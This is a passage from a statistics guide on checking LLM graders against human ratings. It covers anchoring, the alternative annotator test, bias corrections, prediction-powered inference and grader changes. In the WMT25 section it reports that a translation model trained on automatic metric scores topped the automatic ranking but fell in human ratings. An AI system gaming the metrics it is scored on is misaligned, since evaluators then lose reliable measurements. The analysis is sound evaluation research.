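|---|---|---|
| From people who saw no suggestions | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| From people who saw that model's suggestions | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The models' labels were the same in both rows. The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the community. The number of quotes given the label for people who based their vaccine decision on data rose from four without suggestions to 19 with them.

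People also took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 without them, although part of the increase came from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. They felt more confident in their answers with the suggestions, so they are unlikely to report being swayed by them.

Both models are old, and the raters were crowdworkers doing a subjective task. Schroeder and colleagues say that experts might resist suggestions better, but they didn't test this. The suggestions may also have taught people the labelling scheme and improved their work. Even so, the labels wouldn't be suitable for measuring the model's errors, because people who accept its good suggestions will also accept some of its bad ones.

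A much weaker effect would still mislead the support team. The support grader is wrong on 100 of version A's 1,000 answers. If staff see its verdicts and accept half of those mistakes, agreement rises from 90% to 95%, kappa from 0.68 to 0.83, and specificity from 0.70 to 0.84, although the grader has not improved.

So raters must not see the grades, or the grader's reasons for them, until they have recorded their own verdicts. Some less obvious precautions follow from the same rule:

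- Staff should get flagged and unflagged answers shuffled together, because a batch that contains only flagged answers gives away the grade.
- Anyone who read an answer with its grade during the first stage should rate different answers now.
- If staff take a second look at the answers on which they disagreed with the grader, they should also take a second look at some on which they agreed. Revising only the disagreements can only raise agreement.

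### Who should rate, and how many

The raters should be the people whose judgement defines the true rate, or people who can reproduce that judgement. For the support team, that means experienced support staff. Crowdworkers could judge whether an answer is polite, but they don't know whether the menu it describes still exists.

If the assistant also answers in Welsh, someone who reads Welsh has to rate those answers, because a grader that does well in English may not do well in Welsh. This requirement is easy to miss. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used graders in several languages or in languages with few digital resources. It found a tendency to trust the graders too much and reported that adequate human validation is often missing. Qualified raters are scarce in languages with few digital resources, which is partly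 why a grader is tempting there.

With a fixed budget, the team can collect one rating each for many answers or several ratings each for fewer. Collecting one rating per answer covers more answers but doesn't show how much raters differ on the same answer. A sensible compromise is to have three people independently rate the same 50 to 100 answers and one person rate each of the rest.

### When a grader seems to beat people

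A kappa of 0.5 between the grader and the staff may be excellent or poor, depending on how well the staff agree with one another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) brings together ten datasets. Kappa among people was 0.74 for opinions in restaurant reviews, 0.53 for the emotional support that models offered to queer teenagers, and 0.26 for the relationship between two associated words. A grader that reached 0.53 would match the experts on emotional support but fall well short of the raters on restaurant reviews.

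A team can easily make this comparison unfair by accident. Suppose three people each judge 80% of answers correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them will agree on 68% of answers, and their majority verdict will be right 90% of the time. If the team uses that majority as its standard, a model that is also right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, will agree with it on 74% of answers. The model will then look better than the people, although it is only as accurate as each of them.

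In the audit by Abeliuk and colleagues, for example, three people scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the model graders with the average of the three scores.

| Quality rated | Grader | Grader's rank correlation with the average score | Rank correlation between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| How technical the language is | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.56 | 0.28 to 0.35 |
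| How helpful the response is | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.42 | 0.12 to 0.19 |

The researchers think the gap probably exists because averaging smooths out individual raters' noise, and they don't claim that the graders are better than people.

Averaging probably explains only part of it, though. If two people's scores correlate at r, another equally good person's scores would correlate with the average of k people's scores at r√(k/(1 + (k − 1)r)). For technicality, r is about 0.31, so another person would have reached about 0.42 against an average of three, while the grader reached 0.56. For helpfulness, r is about 0.15, so another person would have reached 0.23, while the grader reached 0.42. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations, but the graders seem to have been steadier than a single rater.

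The result also has less flattering explanations. The researchers tried more than one grader and reported the one that correlated best with these same human scores, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new responses. The correlation of 0.15 between people suggests that they had different ideas of what "helpful" means. If so, matching their average isn't much of an achievement.

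### The alternative annotator test

A fair comparison measures the grader and a person against the same other people. The alternative annotator test does this and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a grader can stand in for a human rater. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 randomly chosen outputs. The test then works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater. For each output, work out what share of the remaining raters gave the same verdict as the grader, and what share gave the same verdict as the person left out. For numerical scores, use the distance from the remaining raters' scores instead.
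2. Let ρᶠ be the share of outputs on which the grader matches the remaining raters at least as well as the person does, and let ρʰ be the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the grader does. Ties count towards both.
3. Choose an allowance, ε, for the fact that human ratings cost more. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρᶠ is significantly greater than ρʰ − ε. With fewer than 30 outputs, use a test such as Wilcoxon's that doesn't assume a normal distribution.
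4. Repeat this for every rater, then apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which guards against the false positives that come from running several related tests.
5. Count the raters that the grader still beats. If they make up at least half of the raters, the grader passes.

Here is how the test might turn out if Ana, Ben and Cara each rated the same 100 support answers, with ε set to 0.1.

| Rater left out | Grader closer to the other two | Rater closer to the other two | Tied | p-value |
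|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 10 | 81 | 0.021 |
| Ben | 16 | 10 | 74 | 0.001 |
| Cara | 4 | 10 | 86 | 0.14 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the grader would beat Ana and Ben and pass the test. After the correction, it beats only Ben, so it fails. With 200 answers in the same proportions, it would also beat Ana and pass. Failing on a small sample therefore doesn't show that a grader is worse than people. Still, it is better for a small sample to make a grader fail than to let a poor one pass, as the rule in the dental project could.

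Calderon and colleagues tried six models on their ten datasets. Commercial models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did better than open ones such as Llama 3.1, and passed the test on eight of the ten. These models date from 2024, but a team can run the same test on any newer grader.

The test has a weakness when failures are rare, and Calderon and colleagues discuss changes to it for unbalanced labels. Suppose all three raters fail the same four answers out of 100, and each also fails two more that the others pass. Compared with any one rater, a grader that passes everything is further from the other two raters on four answers and closer on two. With ε at 0.1, it beats all three raters even though it catches none of the bad answers, so the team should also look at sensitivity and specificity. The team should run the test separately for each version, because a grader could pass the test on A's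 answers and fail it on B's.

### Outputs that deserve more than one rating

Sometimes raters disagree because more than one verdict is reasonable. Suppose an answer leaves out a step that the website performs automatically for most customers. Two staff members could reasonably disagree about whether the answer is incomplete or correct.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a workshop paper, distinguishes two reasons a task may have more than one correct rating. A task is ambiguous if the rater lacks context, such as what kind of account the customer has. It is vague if nobody has properly defined a concept, such as "complete". The team can often fix ambiguity by showing raters the account record, and vagueness by editing the rubric.

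Some borderline answers will remain. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that such answers can lead a team to choose the wrong grader. Most evaluations use forced choice, in which a rater must pick one verdict. The alternative is a response set, in which a rater ticks every reasonable verdict.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are clearly correct, 100 are clearly wrong and 200 are borderline. When staff have to choose between pass and fail, they pass 160 of the borderline answers. Grader X passes all 200 borderline answers but also passes 60 of the clearly wrong ones. Grader Y fails all 200 borderline answers and judges every clear answer correctly.

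| | Grader X | Grader Y |
|---|---|---|
| Matches staff on the 800 clear answers | 740 | 800 |
| Matches staff's forced choice on the 200 borderline answers | 160 | 40 |
| Overall agreement | 90% | 84% |
| Verdicts that staff would consider unreasonable | 60 | 0 |

Forced choice favours X because X resolves borderline cases as the staff do, even though only X makes real mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks and found that graders chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

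An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), separates three reasons why raters' verdicts differ. Raters may interpret the task differently, make a slip, or have to pick one of two verdicts they consider reasonable. Only slips are errors, and asking some raters to judge the same answers again a few weeks later can help identify them. A careful rater whose criteria haven't changed should repeat a considered view but not a slip.

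The support team can get most of the benefit by adding a third option, "could go either way", and telling raters to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable. The team then has to decide whether those answers count as correct. In the example, 70% of answers are correct if only clearly correct ones count, and 90% are correct if defensible ones count too. The company's promise of 80% is met only under the second rule, so the team should choose the rule before it sees the results. When doctors rate medical advice for harm, it would be safer to count an answer as harmful if even a fifth of them could reasonably call it harmful.

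### Are human ratings good enough to be the standard?

Some researchers object that people are too unreliable to judge a grader. Feng and colleagues say that people disagree with each other, miss subtle errors in long answers, and favour answers that match their own false beliefs. They cite agreement rates of only 63% and 66% between people on two older tests. On the harder version of their own test, Sage, people were inconsistent on a third of the pairs, even though they spent an average of 10.4 minutes on each.

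The objection is partly right, because even random rating errors can make a good grader look bad. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a rater misjudges 10% of them at random. The rater will mark 260 answers incorrect, but only 180 of those will actually be incorrect. A perfect grader would fail only those 180, so its specificity would appear to be 69%, about the same as the support grader's. If three people rate each answer, make independent errors and go by the majority, the perfect grader's apparent specificity rises to 90%. It is therefore worth having more people rate an answer before blaming the grader for a disagreement, and having them also rate some answers on which the first rater and the grader agreed.

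A majority vote doesn't correct a bias that the raters share, and if the grader has the same bias, the ratings won't expose it. For factual questions, the team can check the ratings against something other than opinion, for example by following an answer's steps on a test account to see whether the subscription ends. Tone can't be checked this way, but there is less need to, because the team wants to know what customers and staff think of it.

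The faults in human ratings also don't make grades produced without human labels more trustworthy. Even Feng and colleagues relied on human judgments to show that Sage works. They compared its results with those from LLMBar, a test whose correct answers come from people, and found a rank correlation of 0.80.

Cost is a weaker objection to collecting human ratings than it looks. Feng and colleagues estimate that using people for a full run of Sage would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days, compared with less than $7 for a cheap model, but that estimate covers 19,500 verdicts. At 10.4 minutes each, one person could compare 100 pairs in about 17 hours, and most support answers take far less time to judge.

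## Correcting the machine scores and choosing the number of human ratings

According to premise 5, human ratings can also correct errors in the machine grades. With a few hundred ratings of randomly chosen answers, a team can turn a misleading raw score into an estimate with a known margin of error. But adding the machine grades often makes that estimate only a little more precise than the human ratings alone would, so the team still needs hundreds of ratings.

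### Undoing the grader's errors

The Rogan–Gladen correction turns a raw score back into a true rate:

θ = (raw score + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1)

With a calibration set (outputs that have both a human rating and a machine grade), the team can estimate q0 and q1 instead of assuming them. Suppose a grader passes 66% of a practically unlimited number of answers. The calibration set contains 100 answers that staff judged correct, of which the grader passed 90, and 100 that staff judged incorrect, of which it failed 70. The estimates are then q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, and the estimated share of correct answers is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36/0.6 = 60%.

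Another 200 ratings would give slightly different error rates, so the estimate needs an interval. Lee and colleagues start from this variance, where p is the raw score, n is the number of machine grades, and m1 and m0 are the numbers of calibration answers that people judged correct and incorrect:

variance of θ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

With unlimited machine grades, the first term disappears, leaving a standard error of 4.3 points and a 95% margin of about ±8 points. The published interval also adds a few imaginary observations to each count, which makes it more reliable in small samples.

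If staff had rated 200 random answers and ignored the grader, the margin would have been √(0.6 × 0.4/200) × 1.96, or about ±7 points. Using the grader therefore made the estimate less precise, partly because dividing by 0.6 magnifies any error in q0 and q1. The correction also loses precision by using the ratings only to estimate q0 and q1, ignoring what they show directly about how many answers are correct. In practice, the correction would take more than 200 ratings, because staff don't know which answers are incorrect until they read them. At a true rate of 60%, they would have to read about 250 random answers to find 100 incorrect ones.

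Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than the same number of ratings used alone. If q0 and q1 are equal and below about 85%, it never does better. At 90%, it does better when the true rate is between 17% and 83%, and at 95%, when the true rate is between 6% and 94%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another test of chat answers.

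They also give a case in which about 200 calibration items are enough for an interval narrower than ten points. The grader has the same error rates as above, but the raw score is 30%, which is what a system with no correct answers would get. The estimate is therefore 0%, and the interval is short because it can't extend below zero. Even here, 200 items seems too few. Their formula gives a range from 0% to about 13% with 100 items of each kind, and the range narrows to ten points only with about 180 of each. At a true rate of 60%, an interval that narrow requires about 280 of each.

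The team can save some ratings by choosing a better ratio of incorrect to correct answers. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each, roughly estimating the error rates, and then aiming for m0/m1 ≈ (1/p − 1)√((1 − q0)/(1 − q1)). For the support grader, this ratio is about one incorrect answer for every two correct ones. In the 60% example, the best split is nearly equal, so there is little to gain.

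When the assumptions hold, the intervals contain the true rate as often as they should. In simulations, they did so about 95% of the time. With GPT-4.1-mini grading Chatbot Arena answers, they contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

### Using the ratings twice

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same ratings. It takes the machine's average over all the outputs and adds a correction, which is the human average minus the machine average on a random sample that people have rated. Suppose staff rate 200 random answers and pass 126 (63%), while the grader passes 136 of the same answers (68%). The grader's pass rate on the sample is five percentage points too high. It passes 66% of all the answers, so the corrected estimate is 66 − 5 = 61%.

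In the tuned version, often called PPI++, the team chooses how much weight to give the grader:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (machine average on everything − machine average on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain version, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. With unlimited machine grades, the best λ is the covariance between human and machine verdicts divided by the variance of the machine verdicts, which is 0.64 here. The grader's pass rate was two points higher on the sample than on the full set, so the sample probably contains slightly too many good answers. A two-point difference in its pass rate corresponds to only about 1.3 points in true quality, so the tuned estimate is 63 − 1.3 = 61.7%.

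The next table compares the margins of error from 200 random ratings and unlimited machine grades. The second column uses the example above and the third uses the support grader on version A.

| Method | True rate 60%, q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.7 | True rate 80%, q1 = 0.95, q0 = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±8.6 points | ±6.0 points |
| Human ratings alone | ±6.8 points | ±5.5 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | ±5.8 points | ±4.4 points |
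| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±5.3 points | ±4.1 points |

With 200 human ratings, the tuned method gives an estimate as precise as about 325 human ratings alone would give in the first example, and about 370 in the second.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this order holds beyond this example. When the labelled outputs are a large random sample, the plain method is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect grader that beats chance. For pass-or-fail grades, the tuned method is as precise as maximum likelihood, which estimates the true rate and both error rates from all the data together.

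For such grades, the team can get nearly the same result in a spreadsheet. In a typical sample of 200, the grader passes 132 answers and fails 68. Staff consider 108 of the passed answers correct (82%) and 12 of the failed ones (18%). The team then applies those shares to all the answers, of which the grader passes 66% and fails 34%, to estimate the percentage that are correct: 66% × 0.82 + 34% × 0.18 = 60%.

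None of these methods can make up for a weak grader. Chen and colleagues used 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena votes for each of three pairs of models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders. They treated a random 10% of the votes as the labelled sample. The graders predicted the votes poorly, with q0 + q1 between 1.14 and 1.46. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with the plain method and 27 to 30 with the tuned one. The 40 to 50 labelled votes alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so even the tuned method seems to have gained nothing from these graders.

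### Why a grader often can't halve the work

The number of human ratings the grader saves depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and people's. With unlimited machine grades, each human rating in the tuned method is worth 1/(1 − ρ²) human ratings used alone. In the first example, ρ² is 0.385, so each human rating is worth about 1.63.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when grades are pass-or-fail and the outputs people rate are chosen at random, no other unbiased method can do better unless it also models how the grader behaves on different kinds of input. They also show that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the grader agrees with people at least 50% of the time but no more often than the evaluated system's true pass rate. A grader that is no more accurate than the system it grades can therefore at most halve the number of human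 ratings needed.

To see why, suppose an assistant gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the grader makes 100 mistakes. If the grader passes 30 of the 100 wrong answers, it catches the other 70, and its remaining 70 mistakes are right answers that it fails. However its mistakes are divided, it fails as many right answers as wrong ones, so half of its flags are false.

At best, the grader flags all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. The 800 answers it passes are then all correct, and the only uncertainty is about the 200 it flags. Each of those is as likely to be right as wrong, which gives it the maximum variance, 0.25. Across all the answers, the remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without a grader, so the team still needs 56% as many ratings. As wrong answers become rarer, that share falls towards 50% but never reaches it.

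The limit is higher for a better grader. If the grader makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the system, each human rating combined with the grader's scores is worth at most 2/ε human ratings used alone. The support grader makes 100 mistakes on version A's answers and version A makes 200, so ε is 0.5. The limit is therefore four, but each rating is actually worth only 1.85.

The savings in the paper's experiments were also below the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, each rating combined with the machine scores was worth less than two ratings alone, except when the strongest graders of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the grader, the figure came close to two for some systems but never reached it. Letting Llama 3.1 405B express its uncertainty, instead of giving a plain pass or fail, saved more, but the figure stayed below two when it graded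 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model. According to the paper, earlier studies of the same approach rarely increased the effective number of ratings by more than 50%.

All those models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem applies to any grader that meets its conditions. A newer grader can avoid the limit if it is more accurate than the system it grades, which is more likely when judging an answer is easier than producing one. A reference answer or the company's policy document can make judging the easier task.

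High agreement between a grader and people doesn't guarantee that the grader will reduce the number of human ratings needed. Suppose 95% of answers are correct and a grader marks a random 5% of all answers as incorrect. It agrees with people 90.5% of the time and its raw score is right on average, but ρ² is zero, so it saves no ratings. Good graders also save little when the property is rare. For the false refund promises that occur in 1% of transcripts, a grader that is right 95% of the time has a ρ² of only 0.14, so each random human rating used with the grader's scores is worth 1.17 ratings used without them.

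### Accepting a little bias

The theorem covers only unbiased methods. Shen and colleagues accept a small bias in exchange for less random error. They use maximum likelihood but keep the fitted error rates within a range they consider plausible. For each error rate, the range is the middle 75% of the values that the ratings in the labelled sample support. The range narrows as ratings accumulate.

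On a set of toxic comments and a set of unsafe chatbot answers, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as tuned prediction-powered inference, which is equivalent to having about 10% more ratings. A second version groups outputs by the grader's confidence and fits separate error rates to each group. It reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when ratings were scarce. The graders were Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, so the gains may be larger or smaller with current models.

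More data won't remove the bias that a wrong range creates. Shen and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which the team fixes the error rates at slightly wrong values, and there the unconstrained method becomes more accurate with enough data. When failures are rare, the most damaging mistake is a wrong assumption about how often the grader flags good answers. Their theory doesn't cover using the same ratings to set the range and fit the model, although this worked well in their tests. The constrained method seems most useful to a team that has a few dozen ratings and can't get more.

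### How many ratings to collect

Kim turns the same arithmetic into a planning rule. The team first works out how many ratings it would need without a grader, n*. It then estimates ρ² from a pilot and decides how many outputs to grade by machine, N. The number of human ratings needed is:

n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1)/(1 − ρ²)]

However large N becomes, the number of human ratings, n, never falls below n*(1 − ρ²). In Kim's main example, n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7, so the minimum is 60. The team needs 92 ratings with 400 machine grades and 65 with 2,000.

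Suppose the support team wants to know version A's true rate to within three percentage points. Without a grader, this takes about 680 human ratings. The team's grader has a ρ² of 0.46.

| Answers graded by machine | Human ratings needed |
|---|---|
| None | 683 |
| 1,000 | 539 |
| 10,000 | 382 |
| Unlimited | 370 |

Having the model grade 10,000 answers instead of 1,000 saves more than 150 human ratings, but grading a million instead of 10,000 would save only about a dozen more. Measuring the difference between A and B to within three points takes more ratings because both estimates contribute random error. If the two samples are independent, it takes about 1,370 ratings per version without the grader and at least 740 with it. Rating both versions' answers to the same questions could reduce these numbers.

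The formula depends on ρ², which a small pilot can easily overstate. If Kim's team collects 65 human ratings because it expects a ρ² of 0.7, but the real value is 0.4, its estimate will be only as precise as one from 106 human ratings alone, not the 200 it planned for. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value or trying a range of values.

If the grader is much better on some kinds of output than on others, staff can rate more of the outputs it grades poorly. Kim considers two equal groups of 500 outputs, with a ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. With the grader's scores, the fewest human ratings that match 200 ratings alone are 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. In Kim's comparisons, this targeting saved at most 13% compared with sampling both groups at the same rate, and about 2% when the grader's quality varied less, so a team with little time can skip it.

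*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a practical guide, recommends a simple minimum of 30 human ratings for each condition and measure. That is enough to use these methods but not to get a precise estimate. If the true rate is 80%, the margin of error is about ±14 points with 30 human ratings alone and ±11 points when they are combined with the support grader's scores.

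The guide also tells teams to adjust the grader's prompt on separate data. If the team rewrites the prompt until the grader agrees with the 30 ratings, those ratings will understate the grader's errors on other outputs. If ρ² is below 0.2, the guide recommends either reporting the human ratings alone or improving the grader and testing it again on other data. At that level, using the grader's scores helps at most as much as collecting 25% more human ratings, so the team loses little by dropping the grader.

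### When the share of good answers changes

Prediction-powered inference needs human ratings of a random sample of the outputs the team is measuring. Suppose the support team instead reuses last month's ratings. Last month, the true rate was 60% and the raw score was 66%. This month, customers ask harder questions, the true rate falls to 40%, and the raw score falls to 54%. The grader still passes 90% of correct answers and fails 70% of incorrect ones.

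| Method, using last month's ratings | Estimate for this month |
|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 60% |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 52% |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 48% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 40% |

Only the Rogan–Gladen correction gives the right answer. The plain method subtracts last month's bias of six points, but the bias is now 14 points because there are more wrong answers for the grader to pass. The correction recalculates the bias from q0 and q1, which haven't changed. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the calibration set's true rate varied from 25% to 75% while the test set's stayed at 50%. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes a different way of adjusting scores but says this kind of correction is more robust when a team can't control which outputs have labels.

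But harder questions may also lead to subtler mistakes. If the grader marks only 60% of this month's wrong answers as wrong, the raw score will be 60% and the Rogan–Gladen estimate will be 50%, ten points too high. A team could not detect this error from the machine grades alone. A new random sample of human ratings avoids both problems, and the tuned method is the better choice for teams that have one. The Rogan–Gladen correction is mainly for teams that have only old ratings or a calibration set built to contain many failures.

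### When the system changes

The grader's error rates can differ between versions, so ratings of A's answers may not correct B's score. Using one set of error rates for both versions can't fix a wrong ranking either, because it only divides the raw gap between their scores by q0 + q1 − 1. If the grader ranked the versions wrongly, the correction keeps that order and widens the gap.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real answers. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions, whose answer key supplies the true labels. The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

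| | Maths, Mistral Large | Maths, Gemma 4 | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +0.3 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −4.6 | −3.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 | −5.7 | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | −0.9 | −0.8 | +14.9 | +13.7 |

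In biology, Gemma 3 was nearly five points better than Qwen, but the correction with shared error rates put it 22 to 33 points behind, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Both graders were much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. When Mistral Large was the grader, q0 + q1 − 1 was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers, barely better than chance, and 0.38 on Qwen's.

Using separate error rates removed the false certainty in biology but left intervals about 100 points wide. Tuned prediction-powered inference identified the right winner but overstated its lead. The labelled sample may have happened to favour Gemma 3, since the overestimate was nearly the same with both graders. With graders this poor, the tuned method relies mostly on that sample.

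Fiedler recommends reporting q0, q1 and q0 + q1 − 1 for each system, and the difference in q0 + q1 − 1 between systems, all with intervals. A clear difference is a reason not to share error rates, but sharing them can be unsafe even without one. In maths, the intervals for the difference included zero, but correcting with shared error rates still made one of two practically tied systems look clearly better.

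When the company replaces the assistant's underlying model, or changes the prompt in a way that alters how the answers read, staff should rate a new random sample of answers. If the grader's error rates have stayed stable across several small updates, the team can reasonably reuse its existing human ratings for the next one.

### When the grader changes

A new grader also has unknown error rates, but the team can measure them by running the grader on outputs that staff have already rated and comparing its verdicts with the staff ratings. This works only if the team kept the outputs and ratings, and if those outputs still resemble what the system produces.

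*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends this test before a new grader scores anything important. It reports that a newer grader isn't predictably stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces, and that changing graders can reorder outputs as well as move all their scores up or down. If the new grader can no longer tell good outputs from bad, the team should withhold its scores. If it orders the outputs differently, the team should grade the old outputs again with the new grader. Adjusting the old scores is enough only if all the scores have moved together.

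OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 in December. A support team that grades answers with GPT-5 and charts the scores can test the replacement now on answers that staff have already rated. It can also regrade the past months' answers with the replacement, so that the whole chart uses one grader. If the company changes its refund policy, some answers that staff passed in the spring may no longer be correct, so staff would need to recheck their old verdicts on refund questions before the team used them to test any grader.

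## What happened when human ratings followed machine grades

A few projects have published both an early machine ranking and later human ratings of the same systems. In the largest, which covered machine translation, the human ratings put a different system first in most languages.

### A translation contest with two rankings

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest on new texts. In 2025 it compared 60 systems, 36 from participants and 24 language models and online services that the organisers added. Having people rate them all would have cost too much, so the organisers used an automatic ranking, AutoRank, to choose about 18 systems per language pair for people to rate.

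*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) ranked systems using AutoRank, which gave equal weight to five scores for most languages. Two scores came from GPT-4.1 and Command A, which graded the translations without seeing a reference translation. The other three came from trained metrics, smaller models that have learned to predict human ratings. So old human ratings shaped three fifths of the ranking, but nobody had yet rated the 2025 translations. The organisers warned that some systems had been optimised for these metrics, and that human ratings would replace the ranking.

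Professional translators and other bilingual speakers then rated the chosen systems in 16 language pairs. In 14 of them, they marked the errors in each passage and scored it from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation model with seven billion parameters, led AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs, all but English–Bhojpuri. Of those 15, people ranked it first among the machines in one (English–Korean), second in three, and third to fifth in nine. In the other two, it came seventh (Japanese) and tied for twelfth (Egyptian Arabic). People gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest or joint highest score of any machine in 13 of the 16 pairs.

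| From English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT's place among machines, by human score | Its human score | Best machine's human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2nd | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Czech | 2nd | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Icelandic | 4th | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Estonian | 5th | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Japanese | 7th | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 12th (tied) | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Suppose a company had chosen a translation system by AutoRank alone. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on AutoRank in 13 of the language pairs that people scored out of 100. In those pairs, its human score was a median of 3.2 points below that of the machine system people rated highest. Many companies could accept that gap, but in Egyptian Arabic it was 74 points.

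The organisers think the training of Shy-hunyuan-MT may explain the difference. Its developers rewarded it for high scores from a larger version of one of AutoRank's trained metrics, and from a grader that used the same prompting method as AutoRank's two graders. Several other systems also fell when people rated them, and at least some of those had used metrics in training or to choose among candidate translations. Keeping the prompt draft with the highest score creates the same problem, but training repeats the selection many more times. The training probably also improved the translations, since Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best of the small open systems in ten language pairs.

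### The graders did better than the blend

AutoRank's failure in Egyptian Arabic came mostly from the trained metrics. All three put Shy-hunyuan-MT first or joint first, but the GPT-4.1 grader didn't.

| System | AutoRank place among the 18 rated machines | Score from the GPT-4.1 grader | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10th | 84.1 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 15th | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8th | 84.5 | 60.6 |
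| Algharb | 3rd | 73.9 | 3.2 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1st | 75.0 | 3.2 |
| Wenyiil | 2nd | 73.3 | 1.4 |

The 18 machines form 150 pairs in which people scored one machine higher than the other. AutoRank put only 60 of those pairs in the same order as people did, fewer than the 75 expected by chance. The Command A grader alone agreed with people on 97 pairs, and the GPT-4.1 grader agreed on 117. The GPT-4.1 grader's five highest-scoring machines were also the five that people scored highest.

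The same grader badly misjudged the level, giving 75 to translations that people scored at 3.2. The organisers report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect they were asked for. A metric that isn't given the target language would probably miss this. The graders' prompt did name the target language, but the GPT-4.1 grader seems to have deducted only a little for the wrong dialect, while people treated it as close to total failure. Random disagreement between raters can't explain the low scores, because the three raters' scores correlated at 0.96 on the passages they all rated. A company whose Egyptian customers are happy to read Standard Arabic might find the grader's scores more appropriate, so the disagreement is partly about the rubric.

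In English–Czech, where AutoRank did much better, the GPT-4.1 grader still beat it, ordering 155 of 170 pairs of machines as people did, compared with 135 for AutoRank. The grader also ranked GPT-4.1's own translations second among the machines, while people ranked them sixth. The Command A grader ranked the same translations first, so self-preference may not explain the GPT-4.1 grader's high ranking.

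Two language pairs are too few to show that prompted graders beat trained metrics in general. The human scores also cover only the half of the test passages on which the systems' translations differed most, while AutoRank used all of them. But some developers have since concluded that prompted graders are better. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model, states that the older trained metrics no longer correlate well with human ratings, and uses GPT-5.6 Sol as a grader instead, without reference translations. This may stop working once developers train against such graders too, and some of the 2025 contestants had already used AutoRank's grading method as a reward.

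### The systems that nobody rated

The organisers also used AutoRank to choose which systems people would rate. They first took the eight best "constrained" systems, which have at most 20 billion parameters, public training data and open weights. They then filled the remaining places in order of AutoRank. Systems that were not selected kept their automatic rank as their official result.

AutoRank placed IRB-MT 22nd for Egyptian Arabic, behind five systems that people didn't rate, so it can only have reached human evaluation through the places reserved for constrained systems. People then ranked it sixth among the machines. One or more of the five unrated systems might have done equally well, but people would have to rate them to find out. Kocmi and colleagues can therefore show which of the systems AutoRank ranked highly were overrated, but not how many good systems it excluded. Similarly,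 staff who read only the answers that a grader flags can't tell how many others it should have flagged.

### The human ratings had faults too

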